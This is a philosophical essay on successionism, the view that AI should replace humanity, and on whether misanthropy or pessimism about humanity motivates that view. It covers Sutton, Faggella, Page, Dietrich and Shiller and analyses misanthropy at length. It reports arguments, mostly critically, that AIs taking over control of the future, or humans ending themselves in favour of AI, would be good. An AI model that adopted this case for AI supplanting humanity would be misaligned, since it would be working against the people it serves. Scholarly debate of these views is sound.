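# Misanthropy and pessimism about humanity as motives for preferring AI successors

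## Who wants AI successors, and where a low opinion of humanity comes in

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to take over control of the future from humanity. An AI successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes humanity's place instead of serving it. Most people who openly support successionism work in or around the technology industry. Their reasons include the direction of cosmic evolution and the happiness that machines might one day feel. Another is that humans are too cruel or destructive to keep control of the future, a charge much older than computers. Misanthropy is a negative moral verdict on humanity as a whole, with or without hatred of actual people. Pessimism about humanity is the belief that humans will not become much better, or that human life will not go well. Successionists propose a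 replacement for humanity, which misanthropes and pessimists have usually lacked.

"Replace" can mean that machines take over the major decisions while people go on living under them, or that no people are left. Successionists often don't say which they mean, though Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report from one of their meetings, describes them as ready to hand over the world even if humans go extinct.

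The word "acceptable" also covers a range of views. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander could imagine ceding the future to AIs if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, kept something like art and philosophy, and did not take over by force. He doubts that such AIs will appear by default, which puts him at the cautious edge of the definition. His conditions all concern the AIs rather than how well or badly humans have behaved.

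### Two neighbouring views

Transhumanists want people to use technology to live far longer, think faster, and perhaps upload their minds to computers. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a 2006 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the reader has just turned 170 and feels stronger than ever. The reader is still the same person at 170. Transhumanists of this kind want more human life, in better bodies or on computers, and don't need a successor.

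In practice, it can be hard to separate transhumanists from people who want AI successors. At the meeting that Vox attended, a biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Alexander thinks merging is unlikely. He points out that people have not merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and that in chess, a human working with a program could beat a program alone for only about ten years. If he is right, some people who now call themselves transhumanists will have to choose between staying human and handing over to AI.

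Other people want humanity to die out without a successor. Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026) describes people who look at climate change and the species that humans have driven to extinction, and conclude that the world would be better off without us. One reader wrote to the magazine's advice column, "I'm disgusted to be a human." An Earth with forests and no people would satisfy this wish but horrify most successionists, who think that the universe gets its value from minds and want more of them.

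Critics sometimes treat these positions as one. In a Commonweal (2023) symposium on Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, Gilbert Meilaender traced both techno-utopian fantasies and the environmentalist case against having children to a fear of the messy, imperfect human body. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Kirsch's book and another by Adam Becker, objects that the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism is false. Ćirković has the stronger case about the proposals themselves, since wanting vastly more life is very different from wanting no more human life. But Meilaender is describing what people feel, and people with opposite proposals can share a feeling, so both critics may be right.

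### What successionists say for themselves

The best-known episode is an argument at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. The Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species, for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Alexander takes this account from Business Insider. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a fuller version of Page's case in his book *Life 3.0*, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces a passage about it from a Wall Street Journal essay. In this version, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that restraining it would be wrong, and that the best minds should win. These are second-hand reports of party conversation, so the exact wording doesn't deserve much weight, but the reports broadly agree. Page appealed to the direction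 of evolution and to fairness between kinds of mind, and neither report describes him as saying that humans are wicked.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and it advocates developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be biological. A website promoting the movement, which Alexander quotes via Business Insider, goes further and disclaims any affinity for biological humans or for the structure of the human mind. This expresses indifference rather than misanthropy, because it makes no negative judgment of humanity.

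Vox describes several prominent figures as sympathetic to e/acc, including the investors Marc Andreessen, who listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who put "e/acc" in his social media bio. This is weak evidence that either man wants humanity replaced, since many people could like e/acc's call to build faster without thinking about its other ideas.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is unambiguous. He organises meetings and a podcast around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. The page for one episode, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, describes the series as an inquiry into what should come after man and how to define and create it. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, where he said that consciousness may be the rarest and most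 precious thing in the universe and that humanity currently carries it like a torch. He suggested that if AI could carry it much further, and have experiences of bliss and kinds of moral value that people cannot imagine, perhaps we should let it.

This is an argument from wellbeing, in a broad sense, and it assumes only that machines could have more of what matters, not that humans are evil. Faggella can still be rude about people. He mocked the idea of tying all our moral aspirations to 23 chromosomes, and he told the Wall Street Journal, with an expletive, that opposable thumbs will not be the eternal seat of moral value. Both jibes are about human limits, not wrongdoing, and someone can want successors that surpass those limits without thinking badly of humans.

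An employee of a major AI company who sat beside Vox's reporter afterwards said he was at peace with humans not surviving. His reason was that AI systems learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, in 2025, has given the fullest public defence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he set out an argument in four steps that succession, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

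1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view about how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Steps two and three are forecasts about research. The claim that the outcome is unstoppable depends on steps one and four, and both are open to doubt. Governments have restricted particular technologies without agreeing on how to run the world. The most intelligent people generally do not hold the most power, although a much larger gap in intelligence might change that. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession is coming, and people can expect something without welcoming it. Sutton grants this, and told Patel that succession could turn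 out well or badly.

His case for welcoming it is separate. He divides the history of the universe into four great stages: dust, stars, planets and life, and now entities that life has designed. People already make intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. The makers of a designed mind would understand it and could therefore change it, and Sutton thinks humanity should be proud to bring about this fourth stage. The abstract for a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also compares AIs to children. No parent would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaves, he told the Wall Street Journal, yet much of the discussion about AI assumes that we want one for AI. In another talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argues that treating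 powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

The comparison with children supports less than Sutton wants it to. Parents do not normally expect their children to displace them by force, and Patel answered that good parents try to give a child sound values before the child has any power. Sutton also regards it as a choice whether people call AIs their offspring and celebrate, or deny the kinship and are horrified. If it is a choice, someone who denies the kinship has made no mistake.

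### Where the low opinion enters

Late in that conversation, Patel pressed Sutton by saying that future generations might be our kin and still alarm us, as a generation of Nazis would. Sutton replied that how people feel about AI depends a good deal on how they feel about change, and that people who think the present situation is good will be wary of change. He called the present situation "pretty bad" and said humanity has not had "a super good track record", though it may be the best thing there has been so far.

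Sutton's view is mild for misanthropy, since he does not argue that humans deserve to lose the future. He argues that they have less to lose than they think, which lowers the standard a successor has to meet. Patel replied that being unhappy with the tsar was not enough for a Russian to decide whether to join the Bolshevik Revolution. This is a good reply because humanity's poor record is a reason to want change but doesn't show whether this particular change would be an improvement.

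David A. Price of the Wall Street Journal asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their end would be OK. His answer depends heavily on that condition. Frank Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, calls the outlook "technological misanthropy", but nothing he quotes from Sutton, Page or Faggella expresses a hope that people will die. Price's name for them, the "cheerful apocalyptics", seems more accurate.

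Price does detect a low opinion of humanity, of a sort. In the extracts that Slashdot carries, he finds two value judgments in what these people say: a distaste for the human body as slow and fragile, and a version of the maxim that might makes right. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told him that some AI researchers privately regard attachment to the human species as a "mind virus" that stops people from seeing that they ought to get out of the way. Criticizing people for being partial to their own kind is at least a moral complaint, but neither that nor distaste for the body amounts to saying that humanity's crimes disqualify it.

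Few people explicitly argue that machines should succeed us because humans are wicked. The philosopher Eric Dietrich is the clearest exception. A general mood of pessimism about humanity is more common. An essay in Aeon on the future of humanism observes that once people see history as a catalogue of human greed and violence, the future seems to belong to someone or something else. It links this to the spread of antihumanism, posthumanism and the view that people should stop having children. Vox's article on falling back in love with humanity claims that distaste for humans now drives people towards transhumanism. Its evidence is the reader's letter and an interview with the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who blames loneliness, exhaustion and lost faith in other people. This may well be enough to show that the mood exists, but it doesn't show how many successionists share it, or whether it led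 them to their view or merely accompanies it.

### How many people hold the view

Estimates of the view's reach conflict. Vox says that it is not fringe, and notes that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium. Not everyone who attended held the view, however. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Lanier says that the believers are few but have great influence. The writer Jasmine Sun similarly says, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may influence decisions for a whole civilisation.

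Surveys that ask whether people would welcome AI successors are hard to find. The large ones ask how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers don't show whether respondents would welcome one. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It also reports responses to a similar question from the self-selected audience at a Harvard event, who gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began.

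The same problem affects surveys of the public. In the 2023 data behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Participants also reported how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, but even "not at all concerned" could come from someone who thinks the event impossible or from someone who would not mind it. In the same survey, 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is among the most important issues in the world, which makes a large hidden bloc of successionists unlikely but doesn't show whether there is a small one.

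### Motive and reason

Suppose a man has loathed the owner of the restaurant below his flat for years, so he calls the health inspector to report rats there. The grudge is his motive, what actually moves him to call. The rats are a first-order reason, a consideration that bears on whether the kitchen should close, regardless of who reports them or why. If the inspector looks and finds rats, the grudge makes no difference, but it matters a good deal if she can't look and has only his word.

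A low opinion of humanity can be a reason for preferring AI successors, a motive, or both. "Humans are incurably cruel" is a claim about the world, and if true, it seems relevant to who should control the future. But someone may also say it because they already felt disgust and then looked for evidence. Or human cruelty may have caused the disgust, in which case the motive and the reason are the same. Vallor treats contempt for humanity as a symptom of social malaise. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces the view's appeal to the strain of working on a technology that one also fears. Either explanation could be correct without affecting whether the charge against humanity is true.

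When someone prefers AI successors because they have a low opinion of humanity, can we dismiss the preference as a product of that opinion, or is the opinion a reason that needs an answer?

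## What misanthropy is: a verdict, a feeling or a forecast

If misanthropy is only a feeling, it may be someone's motive for wanting AI successors, but it gives nobody else a reason to want them. Most people think of it as a feeling. The Oxford English Dictionary defines it as "hatred of mankind", and Alceste, the hero of Molière's *The Misanthrope* (1666), says he hates everyone, some for being evil and the rest for tolerating those who are. A few philosophers have recently argued for treating misanthropy instead as a verdict, which could be true or false.

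### A judgment on humankind

Much of the recent discussion starts from the philosopher David E. Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), which argues that anyone who looks honestly at how people treat animals will reach a harsh verdict on humankind and its ways of living. Ian James Kidd's *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (2021) builds on Cooper and defines misanthropy as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". Toby Svoboda's *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (2022) defends a simpler version, the belief that humanity is morally bad.

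Svoboda separates this belief from three attitudes that people also call misanthropy: dislike of humans in general, hatred of them, and contempt for them. He defines hatred as wishing humans ill and contempt as looking down on them as inferior to oneself. He prefers to defend the belief because we can check it against evidence, whereas a dislike is neither true nor false. He also thinks the belief is morally harmless, since someone who holds it can wish everyone well, treat them properly, and include himself among the bad, as Svoboda does.

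A misanthrope's belief is about humanity as a whole, so he can still be fond of the people he knows. Jonathan Swift wrote that he detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. Svoboda explains this with the example of a man who dislikes humans because he finds them too proud. If one acquaintance turns out to be modest, the man will stop disliking him but still think that humans are too proud. Racists and misogynists are not misanthropes, because they condemn only part of humanity.

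If everyone Swift met had turned out like John and Peter, though, he would have had no grounds for detesting humanity. Kidd describes "confinement strategies", in which a critic of misanthropy admits that people have done terrible things but blames these acts on psychopaths or on unusual conditions such as civil war. To block these strategies, Cooper requires human failings to be ubiquitous, meaning that they turn up almost everywhere people live, and entrenched, meaning that a little moral effort would not remove them.

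It is hard to establish that moral failings are ubiquitous. *An Error Theory for Misanthropy* raises the objection that most people do not experience their lives as the misanthrope's verdict implies they should. If moral failings were so widespread, we would expect more people to notice them. The article replies with an error theory, which explains why people would be mistaken about this. People certainly can overlook wrongs they are used to, as many did in slave-owning societies. But a misanthrope who attributes every favourable report to error makes his verdict very hard to refute, so he shouldn't count the lack of a refutation in its favour.

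The words "as it has come to be" in Kidd's definition leave open what humans are like by nature. The historian Rutger Bregman argues in *Humankind* that most people are decent deep down. Kidd thinks this is beside the point, because people who are decent by nature could still live greedy and cruel lives under the pressure of the societies they have built. In *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* (2023), Kidd argues that practices and institutions are corrupting when they encourage our failings or make it easier to act on them. A verdict on what humanity has become is easier to defend than one on human nature, but it is much less useful to a successionist. If institutions have made people bad, different institutions might make them better, even where the failings are entrenched.

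Judging humans to be bad also requires a standard. In *Humankind, Animals and Misanthropy* (2021), Cooper argues that humankind comes off badly in a moral comparison with certain animals. David Hume thought such a comparison essential to any verdict on our species. The comparison is less fair if animals cannot do wrong, because they then have no temptation to resist. But according to Kidd's *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity*, Cooper holds that animals are capable of virtues. If he is right, the comparison is fairer. Successionists have a harder comparison to make, because the machines they want to compare with humans do not exist yet.

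### Four things people mean by hating humanity

"Hating humanity" can mean a moral verdict, a feeling, a forecast that humans will not improve, or a judgment that human life goes badly for those who live it. A person can have any one of these without the other three.

A historian of the slave trade might conclude that humanity has a rotten moral character, because so many ordinary people profited from the trade or ignored it. She may still like people, expect them to be far better in two hundred years, and think that most of them enjoy their lives. She would then hold the verdict without the feeling or the forecast. Kidd would call her a prospective misanthrope, someone who judges present humanity to be bad compared with what it could become, while a retrospective misanthrope compares it with a lost age of innocence.

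A person can feel misanthropic without holding any misanthropic or pessimistic beliefs. A waiter at the end of a double shift may loathe all of humanity, yet say on his day off that people are mostly decent, that they are slowly improving and that life is good. Misanthropes who do condemn humanity differ a great deal in what they feel. The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi found human life sad. A Buddhist who condemned humanity would have to try not to hate it, since Buddhists regard hatred as one of the three roots of wrongdoing.

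Someone can forecast that humanity will make no more moral progress and still be content. A village solicitor might think that people are about as good as they will ever be, and that this is good enough. He likes them and enjoys life. Someone can also reject this forecast and still condemn humanity. Svoboda points out that the baseball team with the worst record in the league can improve the next season and still not be a good team. He is responding to people who treat falling poverty or rising literacy as proof that humans are good.

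The fourth person is a hospice doctor who admires her patients and expects future generations to be kinder still. But she thinks pain, grief and disappointment outweigh the pleasures in almost every life. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century philosopher whom Svoboda takes as his main example of a misanthrope, had a general argument for a view like hers that doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. He argued that people go on wanting something until they get it, then soon get bored and want something else, so they are never satisfied for long.

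Schopenhauer thought that humans were wicked as well as miserable, and that the misery balanced the wickedness in a kind of eternal justice. Svoboda objects that children who suffer in an ethnic cleansing have done nothing to deserve it. His objection is a good reason to separate the moral verdict on humanity from the judgment about how well human lives go. Victims suffer much of human misery, and it counts against the people who caused it.

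The disgusted Vox reader reported a feeling, and Sutton's complaint about humanity's record was a verdict. Neither of them forecast that people would stay as they are.

### Cruelty, irrationality and ecological destruction

Misanthropes also disagree about what is wrong with humanity. Kidd's students mention cruelty, exploitation and injustice, while a Confucian might object to contempt for tradition and a Christian to godlessness. The three charges that matter most to the case for AI successors are that humans are cruel, are irrational, and are destroying the natural world.

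People are cruel if they cause suffering, know or could easily know that they cause it, and either want it or don't care enough to stop. The charge of cruelty applies to humanity only if such people are more than a small minority. Schopenhauer's main example was American slavery. Svoboda adds that slavery also depended on the many white citizens who owned no slaves but accepted it. Including them extends the charge to more people but makes it less serious, because accepting a cruel practice is usually less bad than carrying it out. The same is true of Cooper's complaint about animals. A great many people eat meat from factory farms, but few of them have hurt a pig themselves. A misanthrope who accuses nearly everyone is therefore mostly accusing them of indifference.

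Irrationality is a different sort of charge, because it is a defect of competence and not in itself a moral fault. People are irrational when they believe things against the evidence, or when they fail to do what would get them what they want. A man with nobody to support who spends his savings on lottery tickets may be a fool, but he has wronged no one. In an essay complaining about the cracking of whips in city streets, Schopenhauer took people's tolerance of the noise as proof of their thoughtlessness. Svoboda suggests that we might call this kind of thoughtlessness an intellectual vice, but he rests his own case on moral failings.

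Irrationality becomes a moral matter when someone could have thought harder and his failure to do so harms other people, as when a surgeon doesn't bother to read the patient's notes. But irrationality can also be an excuse, because the less capable people are of understanding what they do, the less we can blame them for it. A critic who calls humans both hopelessly irrational and thoroughly wicked therefore weakens the second charge by making the first.

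An engineer who merely finds humans slow is not a misanthrope by Kidd's definition, because he makes no moral complaint. If he also thinks himself superior to other people, Svoboda could call him a contemptuous misanthrope, though Svoboda adds that one can look down on an incompetent person and still respect all his rights. Human slowness may be a reason to let a machine keep the accounts, or even run the power grid, but it does not show that slow people deserve to lose anything.

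Svoboda uses a thought experiment to introduce, one at a time, the claims that make up the charge of ecological destruction. A space probe finds a planet where a single species is driving the others to extinction and may soon make complex life impossible, including its own. If the species were like rodents that had overrun their planet, we would think this terrible but would not blame them. The probe then reveals that the species is intelligent and understands what it is doing. It has the technology to stop, or could soon develop it, and stopping would require a substantial but manageable sacrifice. It carries on because those with the power to stop prefer short-term gains for themselves, and most of the others don't much care. Svoboda thinks we would now condemn this species, and should therefore condemn our own, which behaves in much the same way.

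The charge requires that the damage matters and that humans cause it, understand it, and could avoid it without unreasonable sacrifice. It doesn't require that they be irrational, since, as Svoboda observes, an individual who takes the profits and leaves the catastrophe to others may be doing what is best for himself.

I would not rely too heavily on the thought experiment, however, because it makes the species easy to picture as a single agent making a single choice. Humans differ enormously in how much harm they do and how much power they have to prevent it. Svoboda himself says that ecological damage falls hardest on the poor and on future generations. It is hard to see why a subsistence farmer who burns almost no fuel should be condemned with everyone else. A critic could begin a confinement strategy with the farmer's case and put most of the blame on rich and powerful people.

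### What misanthropes do about it

In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant described two ways a misanthrope may relate to other people. The enemy of mankind dislikes people and wants to harm them. The fugitive from mankind avoids people because he expects all of them to harm him, though he may wish some of them well. Kant called the enemy hateful and the fugitive contemptible. He thought both fall short of the love of mankind that morality requires and fail to honour the dignity people have as rational beings.

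In *Kant on Hope's Value and Misanthropy*, Yuen (2024) finds that a 1793 essay by Kant explains how even a conscientious person can become a fugitive from society. Someone who recognises duties to future generations, and keeps meeting people who violate those duties, becomes more likely to withdraw. Yuen uses this explanation to show why hope is valuable for Kant.

Kidd takes two types of misanthrope from Kant, the enemy and the fugitive, but drops the emotions Kant attached to them. Kant linked hatred with attack and fear with flight, but Kidd objects that frightened people also attack and that people often just avoid someone they hate. He therefore classifies misanthropes by what they do. He adds two more stances, the activist and the quietist. An activist takes on large projects to repair humanity's moral condition. A quietist accepts that the condition will probably last and tries to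 live decently and inconspicuously among other people.

Kidd's main example of an activist is Confucius, who thought the culture of his time was badly degraded and responded by teaching, reviving rituals and advising rulers. Kidd's quietist is Zhuangzi, who counted ambition and grand schemes among human failings. Cooper, also a quietist, expects no dramatic improvement in humanity and recommends humble and compassionate relationships with animals. Many misanthropes never settle into one stance. In old age, Confucius swung between carrying on, giving up and wanting to leave, a painful state that Kidd calls the misanthropic predicament.

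An activist does not have to be hopeful about human character. Svoboda expects no moral revolution, but he argues that people still have a duty to reduce the harm they do. Even if humanity fails to prevent dangerous climate change, three degrees of warming would be much less bad than five.

Confucius is a hard case for Kidd's definition, and Kidd admits that it may seem odd to call him a misanthrope. If a man who devoted his life to improving people counts as one, perhaps every serious reformer does. I think a reformer is a misanthrope only if they condemn what people are like, rather than just what they do. One campaigner against factory farming might despise the practice but believe that most people would give up the meat if they saw inside the sheds. Another might believe that people already know and don't care, and that they are just as callous in the rest of their lives. Only the second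 campaigner is a misanthrope, though both may campaign in the same way. Many campaigners probably move between these beliefs, depending on how the campaign is going.

### Where the successionist fits

Kidd's four stances could apply only to successionists who condemn humanity, as Dietrich does, but those successionists don't fit any of them neatly.

Successionists most resemble Kidd's "enemy" when they would welcome human extinction. His category includes people who harm nobody themselves but look forward to a disaster, such as the users of a misanthropy forum who ask when a giant meteor will arrive. But a successionist need not wish anyone ill, and might want the last humans to live long and comfortable lives.

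A successionist might try to borrow a defence from Svoboda, who hopes for a future without humans and their crimes but rejects hoping that people die off. He says that hoping for a state of affairs, unlike willing it, does not involve trying to bring it about. One possible end he mentions for our species is an artificial intelligence that decides to remove us. But an engineer who builds a successor in order to replace humanity is trying to bring that about, so he can't say that he merely hopes for it, and he has to answer for the means.

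Svoboda's hope also gives little support for creating a successor. He takes comfort in the thought that the universe may contain no other beings capable of atrocities like ours. Most successionists want to fill the universe with new minds that can make choices and act on them. A misanthrope who shares Svoboda's hope should find this alarming, unless there is good evidence that the new minds would behave better.

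Like Kidd's activists, successionists have large projects and believe the future could be much better. But the activist wants to repair our moral condition, and whether AI successors would do that depends on who counts as "us". If AIs are humanity's offspring, as Sutton says, building them might be an extreme way for humanity to improve itself. Kidd's *Philosophical Misanthropy* (2020) mentions calls for the radical transformation of humankind alongside calls for its end, and this would be such a transformation. If AIs are not our offspring, replacing us with them would not repair our moral condition, however good they were, just as closing a failing school and opening an excellent one for different pupils does nothing for the old pupils.

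Quietists keep away from grand schemes. The AI company employee who was at peace with humans not surviving sounds like a quietist, but he works for a company engaged in one of the grandest schemes there is.

Kidd says that his list of stances is incomplete, and building a successor because one thinks humans are too bad to keep the future would qualify as a fifth. Merely wanting a better successor would not, because Kidd classifies misanthropes by their conduct, and someone could want one while living as a fugitive or a quietist. The builder agrees with the most extreme enemies that humanity should come to an end, or at least lose its place. Like the activist, he believes that great good is still possible, but he doesn't expect humans to achieve it.

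A misanthrope who prefers AI successors is like a man who gives up on his family and leaves his house to a stranger. A low opinion of his relatives isn't enough to justify this. He also needs to believe that they won't improve, since otherwise he could help them to, and he needs some reason to trust the stranger. Even then, the successionist has a weaker case than the man, who owns his house, because humanity's future isn't the successionist's to give away.

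## The argument from human wickedness to machine successors

The philosopher Eric Dietrich thinks that humans will never improve enough to be trusted with the Earth, and that we could build machines that deserve that trust. He made this argument in a magazine article, *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), and again in *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), a chapter in a book on machine ethics. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits earlier authors with recommending artificial successors, including the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994.

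Dietrich was responding to a television programme that had listed AI among seven possible causes of the end of human life. He wrote that the best thing that could happen to humans, and to the rest of life on Earth, would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. He seems to mean it. Although he headed part of the article "A Modest Proposal", like Jonathan Swift's satirical essay suggesting that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, he insists in the later chapter that the conclusion is "born of good, old-fashioned rationality".

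### Five premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Humans do vast harm to other living things and to one another.
2. Much of the harm comes from dispositions that humans evolved, and education cannot remove them.
3. Machines could carry on what is worth keeping in humanity, such as art and science.
4. Engineers could build these machines without the harmful dispositions.
5. If so, humans ought to build the machines and then withdraw.

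Premise 1 gives a reason to want the harm to stop. Dietrich cites biologists who think up to a fifth of all species could go extinct within 30 years, and E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half could go extinct within a century. "So, humans are asteroids," he writes. On the harm people do to one another, he thinks human depravity outweighs our art, science, sacrifice and heroism.

Premise 2 is meant to rule out the way most people would try to stop the harm, which is to teach humans to behave better. Dietrich is concerned with ordinary people, and sets aside Hitler and Pol Pot as cases that science cannot yet explain. He argues that lying, theft, racism, child abuse and rape are common enough to need an evolutionary explanation, which he takes from disputed work in evolutionary psychology. If he is right, education will either fail or require "draconian social measures". In the earlier article,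 he tells anyone who still wants to try education, "Great! Give it a try, what have you got to lose?"

Premise 3 is meant to defeat an older defence of humanity, that our achievements justify our survival. Dietrich thinks this defence was sound until AI became a real possibility. As long as only humans could produce art and science, ending human cruelty by getting rid of humans would have ended art and science too. If machines can produce them, that reason for keeping humans is gone. Because extinction without a successor would still end art and science, Dietrich says that humankind "shouldn't just go extinct", and he needs a successor where other misanthropes do not.

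The defence still holds until someone has built the clean factory, but Dietrich can accept this because he wants humans to leave only after the machines exist. A more serious problem is that he assumes humanity needs its achievements to justify its survival. Most people don't think an individual has to paint or discover anything to justify staying alive.

Premise 4 is that the successors would be an improvement. In 2007, Dietrich proposed to work out which algorithms govern the human mind, remove at least some of those that make us behave abominably, and install our best moral theories. He allows that there would probably still be some bad machines. Nobody has built machines of this kind, so premise 4 is a forecast. Premise 5 is the moral step, and it could be false even if all the other premises were true.

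### The Copernican turn

Dietrich's account of morality explains why he thinks machines could be so much more moral than we are. A child learns that other people are real beings, with fears and hopes like her own. The harder step is to see that since they are like her, and she matters, they matter too. He calls this the Copernican turn, because she removes herself from the centre as Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. In his view, the more completely people make this turn, the more moral they are, and making it takes sympathy as well as reason.

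He expects machines to make the turn all at once. Our species has been working on it for 200,000 years, but he thinks a moral machine would know that slavery was wrong as soon as it considered the idea. He also thinks that consciousness will come automatically with human-level intelligence, as it did with ours, and that sympathy will come with the turn, though a con man can understand that his victims have hopes and fears without sympathizing with them. He concludes that such machines would be our moral superiors and so would not kill us.

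Dietrich concedes that humans improve too. Children who pull the wings off flies grow up to find it cruel. Nations that once embraced slavery now condemn it, and societies that once only exploited nature now protect some of it. But he points out that progress is slow and incomplete, since slavery is illegal everywhere and still widely practised. He calls humans "morally bounded", meaning that they can improve, but not enough for all life on Earth to flourish.

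This concession weakens his argument more than he admits. Nations turned against slavery far too quickly for evolution to have changed human nature. People can therefore behave very differently while keeping the same evolved dispositions, so an evolutionary explanation of bad behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour will continue. Dietrich needs to show that this kind of progress has a limit and that we are near it. He says that significant further improvement is "extremely dubious", but he has no measure of how much is still possible. He also judges humanity by what the flourishing of all life requires, which is a very high standard. A species could fall short of it and still be well worth keeping.

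Dietrich adds that we have a duty to become more moral, although we have no duty to get better at mathematics or music. He thinks we can't fulfil this duty ourselves, so we must build beings who can. But building moral beings would not make us more moral, so it would not fulfil the duty. Dietrich's best answer is that the point of the duty is to harm as few living things as possible, which we could achieve by replacing ourselves. If so, our duty is to reduce harm, and building successors is only one way to do that.

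### Whether the machines would wonder at anything

Most of the second half of the 2007 article is about an objection to premise 3. Suppose that, to stop the machines from drawing unfair distinctions, their designers give them a purely scientific view of the world. Humans reached that view slowly, through myth and reverence, but the machines would simply be given it. They would never have believed that the sun was a god or that thunder was Thor's hammer. They would be able to feel awe, but nothing would prompt them to, and without it they would not be driven to produce art or profound science. They wouldn't be heroes either, because they couldn't be cowards. They might go on engineering better versions of themselves until they had produced "a race of serene Buddhas", and something of enormous importance would be lost.

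Dietrich calls this Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. Dietrich replies that keeping humans would not avoid the problem, because human science is leading us to the same place. He also replies that the machines would still have the problems of philosophy. They would be conscious without being able to explain it, and they would not know how to reconcile their own point of view with an impersonal one. Philosophers still argue with Aristotle, though biologists gave up his biology long ago. Dietrich expects the machines to notice how strange it is that philosophical problems never go away, and he says that wondering why can lead to a sense of wonder.

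This is a reasonable answer to the worry about awe. It assumes that machines cleverer than us would also fail at the problems we have failed to solve, but if they succeeded, nobody could complain that they had produced no profound science.

Dietrich's answer to the worry about art is weaker, because most songs are not about the problem of consciousness. In the later chapter, he blames much of our worst behaviour on evolved preferences for our kin, for our own group and for mating. But the same preferences underlie a parent's devotion, loyalty to friends and falling in love, which are the subjects of a great deal of human art. He might reply that engineers could keep the devotion and leave out the cruelty to other people's children. But a machine that loved its own child most would make the kind of distinction he wants to abolish, since he says the machines would view themselves and all other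 life "with equal favor".

Dietrich admits that we may not care much for the machines' art. Our dislike may not matter once we no longer exist, but it makes it harder to say that the machines would be continuing our art rather than starting their own. He also never returns to heroism, which he thought was one of the things humans could be proud of.

### Shiller's case without wickedness

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) reaches almost the same conclusion without condemning anyone. It assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, so that they could fall in love, feel exquisite joy or write novels about self-doubt. It also assumes that leaving out the vicious traits that afflict humans will be comparatively easy.

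He adds to these the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make future generations much better off whenever this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist. He includes the last clause because any large policy changes who is born. Suppose a government closes its coal mines. The miners move to other towns, meet different partners and have different children, and after two centuries almost everyone alive owes their existence to the closures. The policy has not made any of these people better off, because without it they would not have existed. But if it leads to better lives, that still seems to be a reason to adopt it.

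Shiller thinks most people already accept the negative version of the principle. They think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit, even if the people who suffered would never have been born otherwise. He can't find a good reason to accept this and reject the positive version. He doubts that the distinction between harming people and merely failing to benefit them makes sense when our choice determines who will exist. He also argues that if only harms to the future counted, we could hardly adopt any major policy, since almost all do some long-term damage.

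Shiller then argues that human lives are "quite suboptimal", and that the land, energy and materials that sustain us could support artificial creatures with much better lives. He concludes that once we can make such creatures, we should arrange for humanity to end and leave them the resources. He compares this to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child would be made of silicon.

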